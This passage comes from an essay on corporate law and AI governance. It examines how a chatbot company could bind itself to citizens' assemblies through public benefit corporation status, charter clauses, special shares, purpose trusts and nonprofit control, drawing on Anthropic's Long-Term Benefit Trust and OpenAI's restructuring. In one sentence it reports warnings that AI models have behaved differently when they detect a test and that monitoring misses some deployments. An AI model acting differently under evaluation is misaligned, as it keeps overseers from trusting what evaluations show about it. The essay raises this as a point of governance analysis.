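When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available under the *Revlon* rule, named for the case that established it. The court held that this rule does not apply to a PBC, because directors who must balance three interests cannot also be required to get the best price. It left open whether judges should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an everyday business decision. The stockholders lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the students or the company's mission.

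Directors of a public benefit corporation lose the protection of section 365(b) if they are uninformed. An assembly's report is good evidence of what affected people want once they understand an issue, so a board that refused to read it would risk losing that protection. In practice, public-benefit status combined with an assembly comes close to a duty to consider the assembly's decision, which is the weakest legal effect a promise can have.

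#### Who can sue a PBC

Section 365(b) also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person benefits from the company's mission or suffers from its conduct. Neither a voter whom the chatbot had manipulated nor a member of the assembly could sue the board for striking the wrong balance.

Only stockholders can bring such a case, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At the $1.3 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, a 2% stake would cost $26 billion. A charity or a convener could afford $2 million of shares, but it would need to buy them early, because stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the decision they challenge was made.

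Winning a lawsuit would still be hard, and directors would rarely have to pay. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance the three interests is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A company that wanted to put more pressure on its board could state in its charter that deliberately refusing to consider an assembly's decision is a breach of loyalty, though it might then have trouble recruiting directors.

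### How much room Anthropic's mission leaves

Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. Almost any decision about a chatbot could fit this commitment. A board could ban tailored political messages because they weaken democracy, or sell them because the revenue keeps a responsible developer ahead of less careful rivals.

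In November 2026, experts made a similar point in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), saying that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also warned that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe they are helping humanity and still not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit. An assembly could help, because most of its members would come from outside the industry.

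In 2022 Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for far more than its directors' advisers thought it was worth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC), he said, could have weighed that concern. His example suggests that PBC status can protect directors who want to put the public first, but not that it can make other directors do so.

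#### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company must give factual information based on those standards and assess its own success. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have anyone check it, although a charter or bylaw can require both.

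Anthropic does more than this minimum. It plans to publish its report every year, and its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The report assesses progress towards five goals:

- AI developers solve the technical problems of safety.
- Safe practices become universal, with the support of law.
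- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares the benefits.

These are goals for the whole world, and Anthropic controls only part of the outcome. Amodei's foreword gives examples of useful work, such as helping teams respond to an Ebola outbreak and finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These are real benefits, but a company could achieve all of them while ignoring every assembly it convened, because none of the five goals concerns the public's control over Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page defines the democracy goal as democracies leading in AI and using it to serve their citizens and promote peace.

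Anthropic assesses its own progress, and the trust that elects some of its directors adds a closing commentary. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their view is more useful than another chapter by management. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article about the share sale, that monitoring remains the company's weak point. He cites Anthropic's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. These gaps would also make any claim that the models follow an assembly's rules less reliable.

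### Writing deliberation into the public benefit

A company could narrow its board's discretion by making public deliberation part of its stated purpose. The law defines a public benefit as a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than stockholders, so the stated purpose should include an effect as well as a procedure. The chatbot company's purpose might be "to give people affected by its AI models an informed and effective say in how those models behave, through representative assemblies".

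The board would then have to consider that purpose whenever it balanced competing interests, and set objectives for it in its report. Useful measures would include how many of an assembly's decisions the company carried out on time, how many it rejected, and how often the chatbot broke the rules the company had adopted. The charter could require the company to publish the report every year and obtain a certificate from an independent body. The convener should not issue the certificate, because it would be judging its own process.

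A precise purpose also protects directors. Cooley advises PBCs to define their benefit precisely, because a vague definition makes it harder to show whose interests the board considered. A board that gave up revenue to follow an assembly could cite charter language that investors had read before buying shares.

The public-benefit purpose would still be only one of three interests the board must weigh, and a board could decide that profits outweighed it in a particular case. Article Nine avoids this weakness by removing the choice. The two work best together, with Article Nine covering the few subjects on which the assembly's decision is final and the public-benefit purpose encouraging the board to follow assemblies on everything else.

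Section 102(d) might let a charter leave the choice of public benefit to an assembly, since its exclusions do not include purpose clauses. But the PBC law requires the charter to identify "one or more specific public benefits", and a court could find that a benefit left for an assembly to choose is not specific.

### Exits from the charter

Delaware's default rules make it fairly easy to remove a charter clause.

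| Exit | What Delaware law normally requires | What the charter can add |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the charter | The board's proposal and a majority of all outstanding votes | A higher vote for any change to the clause |
| Dropping PBC status | The same | A separate higher vote, and public notice |
| Merging | The board's approval and, in most cases, a majority of all outstanding votes | A higher vote unless the surviving company keeps the clause |
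| Moving to another state | The board's approval and a majority of all outstanding votes | The same condition for the company's new charter |

#### Amendment

Anthropic has already changed the wording of its mission. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change may be harmless, but a company could use the same procedure to delete a duty to an assembly from its charter.

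Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, requires a majority of all the votes that stockholders could cast to amend the charter, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. This protects a company with many small investors, but offers little protection if one holder has a majority. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general votes through a special share, which is enough to pass an amendment proposed by the board unless the charter or a separate class vote requires more.

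#### Dropping public-benefit status

When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, a company needed two-thirds of its stockholders' votes to give up the status. In 2020 the legislature removed that requirement, along with the right of dissenting stockholders to have the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. It wanted to encourage companies to become PBCs by making the decision easier to reverse. Some did, including the software company Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021. But the easier exit also made the status less useful to a company that wants to bind itself.

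An AI company can drop its public-benefit status without attracting much attention. Elon Musk's company xAI was formed in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a similar form under Nevada law. It had dropped the status by May 2024, but few noticed until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public mission. Gadinis notes that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has since absorbed xAI.

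When xAI dropped its public-benefit status, nobody outside the company had a right to be told or to object. A listed company could not keep such a vote secret, because it must send its stockholders the proposal beforehand. A private company's charter could require 90 days' public notice before the vote, which would give employees, customers and journalists time to react. The charter could also restore the old requirement of a two-thirds vote.

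#### Mergers

A merger can replace a company's charter without a formal amendment. If the chatbot company creates an empty subsidiary whose charter has no Article Nine and then merges into it, the business continues under the subsidiary's charter and the assembly loses its power.

Delaware's courts have allowed companies to avoid charter protections by merging when the drafting was careless. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), holders of a class of Warner shares had a right to vote on charter changes that harmed them. They got no vote on a merger that took those shares away, because the harm came from the merger and not from an amendment. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a new subsidiary. Avatex's charter protected one class of stockholders against harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court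 held that those words entitled the stockholders to vote on the merger. Paragraph 5 of Article Nine names mergers and conversions so that its protections cover them too.

The company might also sell the chatbot to an outside buyer, whom its charter does not bind. Article Nine could define such a sale as a transaction that weakens the article, unless the buyer agrees by contract to the same restrictions.

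#### Moving to another state

Until 2022, a Delaware company needed the consent of every stockholder to convert directly into a company of another state. It now needs only a majority of the outstanding votes. Tesla used this procedure to move to Texas in 2024.

Courts are unlikely to prevent such a move. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), stockholders of the travel company TripAdvisor argued that its controlling stockholder wanted to reincorporate in Nevada to reduce the risk of lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because the company was not trying to escape liability for past conduct. A chatbot company that moved during a dispute with its assembly might face closer review, but one that left a year earlier probably would not.

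Even if the new charter copied Article Nine word for word, the law governing it could change. Since 2025, for example, Texas has let listed companies bar stockholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1.3 trillion, 3% would be $39 billion. Article Nine should therefore treat the loss of a practical right to sue as weakening the promise.

### Supermajorities and class votes

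Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a higher vote for any corporate action. Under Section 242(b)(4), stockholders need the same higher vote to change that requirement. Without this rule, a simple majority could delete the supermajority clause and then delete Article Nine. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990) that a supermajority requirement must be clear and unambiguous.

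The right supermajority threshold depends on who owns the company. If founders hold 50.1% of the votes, they need only about a third of the other votes to meet a two-thirds requirement, but about four-fifths to meet a 90% requirement. A threshold can also rise as the risk grows. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the stockholder vote needed to change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent was designed to increase over time, as the company's technology became more powerful.

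Paragraph 5 of Article Nine sets two voting thresholds because a single, very high one could trap the company with a bad rule. Section 102(d) does not exclude voting requirements, so the required vote can depend on an assembly's determination. A majority of stockholders can remove Article Nine if an assembly agrees that it has become harmful; otherwise, removal requires 90%. This gives the assembly great influence over amendments without a formal veto, which Delaware law may not allow an outsider to hold. A court could still object if the higher threshold were so extreme that the assembly effectively had a veto.

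In Britain, section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company's articles, the equivalent of its charter, set stricter conditions for changing a particular provision than the usual 75% vote. An assembly's approval could be one of those conditions. The shareholders could still remove the provision unanimously, which is realistic in a company with three founders but not in one with thousands of investors.

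Any supermajority requirement counts only stockholders' votes, so even a 90% threshold might be met if selling tailored messages would raise the share price. A class vote can give the decision to someone who does not profit from those sales. Under section 242(b)(2), a class of shares votes separately on any amendment that would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights", and the other stockholders cannot outvote it.

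This works only if the power belongs to the class itself. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, holders of non-voting shares claimed a separate vote on an amendment that made it harder to sue the companies' officers. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them because the right to sue belonged to stockholders in general, not to their class in particular. Article Nine, as drafted, restricts the whole company and gives no class of shares its own rights, so deleting it would not require a class vote. To require one, the company would have to give a separate class of shares the power to approve changes to the article and choose a holder who would use that power for the assembly.

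## Trusts and special shares

A special share carries a defined power but has little or no economic value. The chatbot company could create a class of stock, Class D, with a single share. The share would pay no dividend and only $1 if the company closed down, but nobody could remove or weaken Article Nine without the holder's written consent. The holder would earn nothing from tailored political messages and so would have no financial reason to consent.

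### How a share with no value can carry power

Investors usually get votes in proportion to the shares they buy, but Delaware law does not require this. Section 151(a) of the General Corporation Law lets a charter create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Section 141(d) lets the charter give a class the right to elect one or more directors. A company can therefore sell non-voting shares that carry a claim on its profits, and issue a separate voting share that does not.

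A veto lets the holder block a particular step, such as deleting Article Nine. A right to elect directors affects the whole business but gives less direct control, because directors must use their own judgment, whoever elected them. Suppose the holder of a special share elected four of the chatbot company's seven directors, and those four voted to stop following an assembly's recommendations on political advertising. The holder could replace them but could not reverse their vote.

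A poorly drafted charter can make the share worthless. If it authorises 100 Class D shares, the board could issue the other 99 to an ally, who would then outvote the original holder. If it lets the company redeem the share, the company could buy back the veto for $1. The charter should authorise exactly one Class D share and forbid its redemption. Delaware law gives a class of shares a vote on charter amendments that would harm it, but not automatically on mergers or conversions, so the charter should also require the holder's consent to those.

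The company should issue the share before it lists on a stock exchange. Nasdaq's rules generally stop a listed company from reducing the voting rights of its existing public stockholders, but a company may list with unequal voting rights already in place. A veto over one article would probably cause less difficulty than a right to elect most of the board.

### Why a trust holds the share

Somebody has to own the share. The company cannot vote its own stock, an assembly disbands after a few weekends, and an individual might die, go bankrupt or be tempted to sell.

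A trust avoids most of these problems. The trustee legally owns the share but must use it as the trust document directs. The trustee's personal creditors cannot take it, and when a trustee dies or resigns, a successor takes over.

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children for whom a parent sets money aside, and a beneficiary can sue a trustee who misuses the property. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Courts traditionally refused to recognise such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, because nobody could sue a trustee who ignored it. But section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code permits a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to achieve, and allows the trust document to name people who may enforce it. If the document names nobody, a court can appoint someone. English law still rejects most purpose trusts that are not charitable, so a British company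 would more naturally have a nonprofit company hold the share.

The choice of enforcer determines who can bring a complaint to court. The chatbot company's trust document could give the right to enforce the trust to the convener and to anyone who has served on an assembly. If only the company had that right, a trustee who wrongly agreed to delete Article Nine would face little risk of being sued, because the company would welcome the deletion.

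The document also specifies who appoints and removes trustees. If the company did, it would control the people meant to oversee it. Existing trustees could choose their successors, which limits the company's influence but may produce a closed group. An outside body could also choose them, although few companies have tried this.

A tax clause can undo this work. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board is an irrevocable Delaware trust, and its current agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) includes a "substitution power". Such clauses typically let the person who funded a trust swap its property for other property of equal value. This does little harm when the trust holds money. But a Class D share has almost no market value, so a company with a substitution power might take it back for a few dollars.

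### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the best-known example in AI. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. In 2023 it replaced the planned committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

The trust received a new class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. It also gained the right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trust time to act through the directors it has elected, but no power to veto the action.

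#### The company's reasons

Anthropic explained in 2023 that public-benefit status allows directors to consider the public's interests but gives them little incentive to do so. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive shares as pay. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have dealt with its developer. Anthropic meant the trust to make a majority of directors answer to somebody who would weigh those people's interests.

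Anthropic expected the trust to focus on extreme risks and leave everyday business to management. As an example, it said leaders might rush a model to market before checking whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The trust's powers would grow slowly so that the company could correct mistakes in the new design.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They included the heads of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they do so. The lawyers compare this process to the way a hospital board chooses its own new members.

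A separate agreement lets the trustees ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the likely benefit.

The trust's purpose includes the company's profits, its mission and the people it affects. Only the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, have an express right to enforce that purpose. Those stockholders could take the trustees to court for neglecting investors, but a user could not take them to court for neglecting the public.

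#### Changing the trust without the trustees

Anthropic wanted to make the trust hard to remove but doubted that it had got everything right. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes under the 2023 design:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, even if the trustees object.

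Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" and made the required majority rise over time, partly because it expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience with the trust. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference work, one version of the test until November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and non-voting preferred shares. An alternative required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

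Early criticism focused mainly on these provisions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's independence while the rules for overriding it were secret. If a few large investors could together reach the override threshold, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it.

By October 2026 the charter itself gave stockholders no way to override the trust. As loops found, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic published the agreement later that month with the papers for its share sale. A company copying the design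 should take its thresholds from the filed agreement and charter, since the 2023 descriptions give no figures.

The chatbot company would face the same risk. Its charter might let only the holder of the Class D share approve a change to Article Nine. But if stockholders can rewrite the trust document, they can instruct the trustee to approve the change. The trust document therefore needs to be as hard to amend as the charter.

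#### The structure at the November 2026 listing

At its listing, Anthropic had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
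| A | Ordinary investors, including the public | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Classes T and F each contain one share. Issuing more Class A stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share generally votes in proportion to the Class A votes. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

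*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google owned about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, but their shares carry no general vote. The early fear that big investors would overrule the trust is therefore now less pressing, and the founders' influence matters more.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one of the four trust-elected seats, called the "designated" seat. It can also object if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. In either case, the committee can send the decision to a vote of the company's employees.

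This rule could decide who controls the board. The trust can freely choose three directors, the same number that the founders can elect. It needs the designated seat for a majority, and employees can obstruct its choice for that seat. Employees may care a great deal about Anthropic's mission, but many also own shares or have colleagues whose jobs depend on the company's growth.

The founders are also represented on the nominating committee, which can resist the trust. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require the committee to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule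 the trust.

Once most founders have left Anthropic and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquires the Class T share, other provisions would still require directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

### What the trust can do for the public

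The trust gives an outside holder power over the jobs of Anthropic's directors, which public-benefit status does not. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". Stokel-Walker adds that changing it would require substantial agreement among several parties.

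Frazier worries that the arrangement relies heavily on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the original trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trustees less independent. Since then, trustees have chosen one another. According to Zinner, they now decide by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee, and can renew one another's terms indefinitely.

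In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. One place was vacant, and Shah was the only original trustee left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its members are well qualified to ask a board hard questions, but they were not chosen to represent the people who use Claude or are affected by it.

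The trust was also slow to use its power. A schedule published in 2024 would have let it elect three of five directors by that November. Its appointees first formed a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined a board of seven. They lost it in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The seat was still empty in late October, which left three trust-elected directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the vacancy had much the same effect as weakening the trust.

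These facts were harder to assess because the trust agreement stayed secret for three years after Anthropic announced the trust. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque. Publication of the agreement answers much of this criticism, but outsiders still cannot see how the trustees reach their decisions.

For a company that wants to bind itself to public deliberation, the larger problem is that the trustees must serve the trust's purpose but are not accountable to any public process. If an assembly told Anthropic not to offer tailored political messages and the board refused, the trustees could replace directors, but the trust's purpose, like the company's mission, is broad enough to let them accept the refusal. The trustees could consult an assembly before appointing a director, but the 2023 design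 does not require them to, and the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

### Older special shares

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, has a purpose trust with more complete control than Anthropic's. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting shares, about 2% of the stock, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that receives the profits the company does not reinvest and spends them on protecting the environment. This left no outside investors to demand higher returns, so the trust does not have to share power with stockholders as Anthropic's does. But the family and its advisers oversee the trust, so the public has no more say than it has at Anthropic.

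An AI company that needs billions of dollars from investors can learn more from news publishers, which have long used special shares to protect editorial independence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust controls the class of stock that elects most of the board.

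The news agency Reuters kept the protection of its principles separate from both family and management. When it listed its shares in 1984, it issued a Founders Share to a company whose directors act as trustees of Reuters' independence and freedom from bias. If anyone tried to take control of Reuters without the trustees' approval, that one share could outvote all the others. Judges from the European Court of Human Rights have sat on the committee that vets new trustees, so the trustees do not choose their successors entirely alone.

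In 2008 the trustees who controlled Reuters' Founders Share let the Thomson family's holding company take a majority stake, although the rules had capped any single holding at 15%. They judged that the deal, with safeguards, was compatible with the principles. They may have been right, but the decision was theirs to make. A protection is less certain when trustees can waive it on their own judgment than when they must first ask an assembly.

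Guardians with a broad remit can also provoke opposition. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the independent directors could act regardless of the damage to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". An AI company's investors would have the same worry about a trust that could enforce the public's wishes on any subject.

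### Adapting the trust to an assembly

The chatbot company could give the public influence over a special share by letting the public choose the trustees, letting an assembly tell the trustees how to vote, or limiting the share to protecting Article Nine.

#### Trustees chosen by lot or by an assembly

The simplest option is to change how the trustees are appointed and keep their powers the same. The trust document could have them chosen by lottery from people who have served on an assembly, much as Ostbelgien fills its Citizens' Council.

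Such trustees would not be chosen by the company or by one another. They would still decide for themselves which directors to elect, and those directors would still use their own judgment. The arrangement therefore avoids the legal objection to directors who promise to obey an outsider.

But five people are too few to represent the public. Suppose 60% of the population would support a rule after hearing the evidence. If the company picked five trustees at random, opponents of the rule would have a majority about 32% of the time. In a random assembly of 100, they would have a majority less than 2% of the time. Matching trustees to the population by age, region and income would help a little, but five people cannot reflect many traits at once.

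Trustees chosen by lot would also have to judge candidates for the board of a very large company, perhaps while its executives and their lawyers lobbied them. They would owe fiduciary duties under trust law and could be sued. They would need their own advisers, a salary and insurance, and the company should not be able to withdraw any of these.

An assembly could instead elect the trustees. Its members would review each candidate's record, interview the candidates and vote. The trust could then have experienced members who did not choose one another. The company could point out a candidate's conflict of interest but should not have a veto. The convener should invite open applications, because whoever draws up the shortlist could otherwise decide the result.

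If trustees served three-year terms, with one or two places open each year, a new assembly could replace trustees who had grown too close to the company. A cautious company might start by letting an assembly fill two of the five places. That would bring in outside views and information but leave the other three trustees able to outvote the new ones.

Having the assembly elect the trustees makes them more legitimate but does not make the public's decisions binding, because the trustees would remain free to disagree with the assembly. A trustee might sincerely support the ban on tailored messages when interviewed, then change position a year later after seeing the company's finances.

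#### A trustee who must vote as an assembly directs

The trust document could remove that freedom. Delaware's law on "directed" trusts, section 3313 of title 12, lets a trust document require the trustee to follow instructions from someone else, called an adviser. The trustee is generally not liable for following them, except for wilful misconduct. A professional trust company could therefore hold the share and carry out the assembly's decisions, leaving matters of judgment to the assembly.

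Stockholders may generally vote as they like, so a trustee who holds stock can promise to vote as an assembly directs, even though a director cannot. If the trustee held a veto share, the assembly's members might vote on whether the company may sell tailored messages, and the trustee would give or refuse consent accordingly.

The nearest existing model is the agreement for the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. In a 2023 amendment, the parties that give the trust money commit that they "intend to follow" the Board's individual content decisions (Oversight Board, 2023). This commitment is weaker than it looks, because the parties could change their minds. The chatbot company's trust document should say that the trustee "shall vote" as the assembly decides, unless an instruction is unlawful or outside the assembly's remit.

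A directed trustee faces a problem if the share elects directors and the trust document automatically penalizes them for their votes. If the trustee had to remove every director who opposed an assembly's rule, the directors would know before each vote that they would lose their seats for exercising independent judgment. The agreement in *Abercrombie* contained a similar threat. It would be safer for an assembly to consider removal after the vote, hear the directors' reasons and decide case by case. The charter must also let the share's holder remove the directors it elected without proving misconduct, because Delaware law does not guarantee that right when directors serve staggered terms.

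The assembly's members also take on some legal risk. Delaware law treats people who direct a trustee as fiduciaries unless the trust document says otherwise, so the document should state that the members are not fiduciaries. The convener should certify a single decision so that the trustee does not have to interpret 100 people's views. If the share can elect most of the board, its holder may also count as a controlling stockholder.

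A directed trustee must also carry out a bad decision, even if the company paid for misleading briefings or a biased convener wrote a loaded question. The trust document can reduce this danger by letting the trustee refuse an instruction if an independent reviewer finds that the convener broke the rules of the process. It should not let the trustee refuse an instruction just because the decision seems unwise.

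#### A share that protects one clause

The narrowest design gives the share no say over directors or products. Its holder can only prevent the company from removing the promise. The chatbot company could add this article to its charter:

> Article Ten. (1) The Corporation shall issue one share of Class D stock to the Deliberation Trust and shall never issue another.
>
> (2) The share carries no dividend and no more than $1 on liquidation. The Corporation may not redeem it, and the holder may transfer it only to a successor trustee.
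>
> (3) No amendment, merger, conversion or other transaction that would remove or weaken Article Nine or this Article takes effect without the holder's written consent.

The trust document would require the trustee to give that consent if an assembly had approved the change, and forbid the trustee to give it otherwise. It would also ban any payment for consent.

Article Nine's main weakness is that stockholders with 90% of the votes could remove it without an assembly's approval. Article Ten would fix this by also requiring the trustee's consent, however large the majority. This requirement is easier to defend than an outsider's veto, because the trust is a stockholder and the power belongs to its class of stock.

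The share also lets the trustee enforce the promise. As a stockholder, the trustee could use section 124 to ask a court to stop the company from selling tailored messages in breach of an assembly's decision. The trustee would have no profits to lose by suing, and the trust document could require it to sue once an independent tester found a serious breach. This works only if the trust has enough money of its own to pay lawyers.

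Investors would find a veto over one clause easier to accept than a trust that elects most of the board, because they could read the whole restriction and estimate its cost before buying shares. But the share would not extend what Article Nine covers. If that article covered only tailored political messages, the trustee could not object to a chatbot that manipulated users into buying things, even if an assembly strongly opposed it.

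The veto could also trap the company if the convener closed down or became incompetent, because nobody could obtain an assembly's approval. Anthropic dealt with the risk of a bad design by letting a supermajority of stockholders override its trustees. The chatbot company should not copy this, since its stockholders may profit from ending the promise. The trust document could instead let a court appoint a replacement convener if no assembly has met within a year of a proper request. The replacement would then ask a new assembly whether to keep, change or abolish the promise.

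## A nonprofit parent supervised by attorneys general

The share in Article Ten protects the promise only if somebody enforces it. A trustee may run out of money, and a convener may lose interest or close. Charity law adds another enforcer, the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), whom neither of them appoints.

### Why charities have a public enforcer

A charity has no stockholders, and its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. The people it benefits are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so the attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general does not need to own shares or prove a personal loss to ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused money or remove directors.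 No public official has comparable power to enforce Anthropic's trust.

Courts can hold a charity to the particular purpose it chose, even if its directors would rather do something equally worthwhile. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California nonprofit leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. A state appeals court sided with the attorney general because the nonprofit's articles committed it to running a hospital. Similarly, if a charity held the chatbot company's special share and its stated purpose was to carry out assemblies' decisions, its directors could not switch to funding AI research, even if they thought that would do more good.

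An attorney general can also intervene when a charity controls a business. In 2002 the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School, which held 77% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trust gave up. The attorney general was running for governor at the time, and the sale was deeply unpopular in the town. An elected official may be less eager to defend an assembly's decision if voters dislike it, and nobody can force the official to sue.

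### The 2023 board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business it set up in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety.

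The directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees. The directors had also explained their decision so briefly that potential supporters had little to defend.

An assembly would face a similar problem if its only sanction were to replace the company's leaders. Refusing one product would threaten fewer jobs, so employees would have less reason to resist. An assembly can also publish its evidence and reasons with its decision, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

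### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit with a minority stake and a programme of charitable grants. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could review the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired Moelis & Company, the bank whose stockholder agreement had caused the dispute over section 141(a), as financial adviser.

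The review also gave the two officials a way to raise the safety of OpenAI's products. In September 2025 they wrote to the board about inappropriate chatbot conversations with children, and noted that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much Chatter?*

OpenAI had by then dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and received 26% of the shares. Jennings issued a statement of no objection with a list of conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that contains largely the same commitments in more detail (California Attorney General (2025)).

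#### Power over the directors

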